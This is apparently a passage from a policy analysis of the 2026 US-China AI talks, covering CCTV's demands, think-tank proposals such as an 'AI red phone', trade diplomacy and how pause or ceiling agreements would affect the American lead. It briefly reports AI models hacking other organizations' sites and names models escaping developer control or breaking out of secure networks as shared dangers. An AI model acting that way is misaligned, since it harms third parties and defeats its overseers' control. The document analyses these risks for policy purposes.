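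Around the end of August, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms for the September talks. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a translation. CCTV wanted the two sides to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. It also wanted the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally. It said that before asking China to restrict its models, Washington should investigate its own companies, make them disclose how their "identification mechanisms" work, and subject them to outside audits. CCTV named Anthropic as the reason for this demand.

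The think tank considers the demand about American companies mostly met already. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The think tank's assessment seems generous, because the audits were more than a year away, the federal framework for vetting new models was secret, and a Chinese negotiator would want a commitment from the federal government rather than Illinois. But the United States could meet the demand without giving China any chips or technology, and many Americans want the same rules for their own reasons.

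Agreeing on what counts as a genuine security threat would be much harder. Washington says it restricts chips to protect national security, and Beijing calls the restrictions an attempt to hold China back, so any general definition would reopen the dispute over chip controls. Negotiators could avoid this by starting with a short list of dangers that both governments fear regardless of who causes them, such as an engineered virus or a model that escapes its developers' control. The Center for American Progress also recommends starting narrowly, and cites a Chinese suggestion that the two countries jointly test, and perhaps regulate, any AI abilities that "could genuinely cause serious harm."

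The think tank proposed five results for the September talks. The governments adopted the red phone and part of the working group:

| Proposal | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September, without a definition of an incident |
| A shared definition of a security threat serious enough to justify slowing down | None announced |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue with a date, but on "risks and benefits" in general |
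| A joint declaration in favor of publishing research on alignment and control | None announced, though Bessent expected to exchange testing methods |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control and possible pacing | Separate announcements, with no promise to discuss pacing |

The most original proposal is to publish safety research. The Center for American Progress argues that a country loses no lasting advantage by sharing better ways to control AI, because an uncontrollable model built by a rival would endanger everyone. It thinks the United States might gain even if China published nothing in return, since Chinese labs could build American safety methods into the open-weight models they release worldwide.

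Safety research is hard to share with a rival because it often also makes models more useful. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A government protecting a lead of a few months would have to judge which findings would mainly help the rival catch up.

### Why the talks began

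In May, Bessent gave the supporters' explanation when he told CNBC that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". He doubted there would be any if China were ahead. He was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in presenting the talks as a sign of American strength. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators had an equally self-flattering explanation, which was that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

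The timing does not fit Bessent's account well. If the American lead alone had brought China into talks, they should have started sooner. The United States was also ahead throughout the previous year, when no talks took place, and its lead in cybersecurity was longer through most of 2025 than in 2026, by the British AI Security Institute's measurements.

The summer's AI incidents came too late to explain the opening. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, two months after the Beijing summit, that their models had hacked other organizations' sites. But the disclosures may explain why the agenda changed. In May, Bessent talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. The September agreement set up a channel for incidents, which could include accidents at the companies.

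Trade diplomacy explains the timing best. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led the talks, and officials discussed AI alongside tariffs. After the May summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promoted the results as a success for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". Trump and Xi planned four meetings in one year, and a promise to talk about AI was an easy way for them to have something to announce at those meetings.

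But trade cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025 without starting AI talks. Mythos appeared between that meeting and the one in Beijing. Trade diplomacy probably provided the occasions to meet, Mythos prompted the two governments to discuss AI, and the summer's incidents shaped the channel. The American lead may also have contributed, since an American company had built Mythos and China seemed to have no equal to it. But in that case, both governments were also responding to a danger they could see.

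If trade made the talks possible, a trade dispute could end them. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce runs only until January 10, 2027. She quotes the consultant George Chen, who considers farm trade a much easier subject for the two countries than AI or chip controls.

### How well the two predictions did

A declared bid for dominance does not make talks impossible. The Trump administration announced its race for "global dominance" in July 2025, and ten months later China agreed to discuss AI. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and China had attended the Bletchley summit two weeks after an earlier tightening.

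The critics have a stronger case when they claim only that the aim of dominance limits what talks can achieve. The Straits Times reported that in September Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent had already ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not join one. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In a stag hunt, such statements give Beijing a reason to race because they lead it to expect no American restraint.

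There is less evidence that Chinese officials use American ambitions in the same way. Chinese commentators mostly cite American curbs as a reason to become self-sufficient in chips, rather than as a reason not to slow AI down.

Limits may also have stayed off the agenda for reasons other than the race. Trump dislikes strict AI regulation in general and said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he would not allow it, so he might have refused a limit even if China had no AI industry. Biden's officials talked less about dominance but never negotiated a limit on the pace of AI either.

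Supporters expected a lead to win favorable terms as well as meetings, and their prediction has had only modest success. China accepted a channel that the United States had proposed, but it agreed to no announced limits on its models, its chip industry or its labs' use of distillation.

Bessent's reasoning also suggests a problem for the strategy, because if China would see no need to talk when ahead, the United States has less need to talk while it leads. A longer American lead could therefore make Washington less willing to accept limits, even as it makes Beijing more interested in them. It was American officials who publicly ruled out a slowdown in 2026.

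### Agreements that leave the leader in front

A country that wants to stay ahead can accept any agreement that does not shorten its lead. Suppose American models are three months ahead and both countries normally progress at the same speed. Different agreements would then have these effects:

| Agreement | American lead afterward |
|---|---|
| Both warn each other of incidents and keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons | 3 months |
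| Both stop for six months, then resume | 3 months |
| Both continue at half speed | 6 months, with the same gap in ability |
| Both stop for good at the same level of capability | None, once China reaches that level |

If both sides kept to a pause, the United States would keep its whole lead. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead applies when China continues at full speed. A joint pause would be harder for China to accept than for the United States, because China would be agreeing to stay in second place. Its leaders would agree only if they feared losing control of AI more than they disliked being behind, or if they got something in return, such as chips, which would shorten the American lead.

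China would probably find a common ceiling more attractive because it would let China catch up. A United States committed to staying ahead would have to refuse, because it would lose its lead in model quality, even though it would still have several times as many chips and could run far more copies of equally good models. A government could accept that loss if it wanted only to deter attack, but not if it wanted to impose terms.

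Either kind of limit would need inspections, unlike a warning about an incident. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but they would also have to watch research, because much recent progress has come from better methods rather than bigger training runs. The leading country has more secrets to lose from such inspections.

Talks about testing are an easier place to begin, and they suit a government mainly interested in competing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that AI safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would learn similar things about the United States. If evaluators in both countries used the same tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking out of a secure network, the two governments would have a common way to tell when a model had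 become a security threat. They could then discuss where to set a limit without first agreeing on chip controls.
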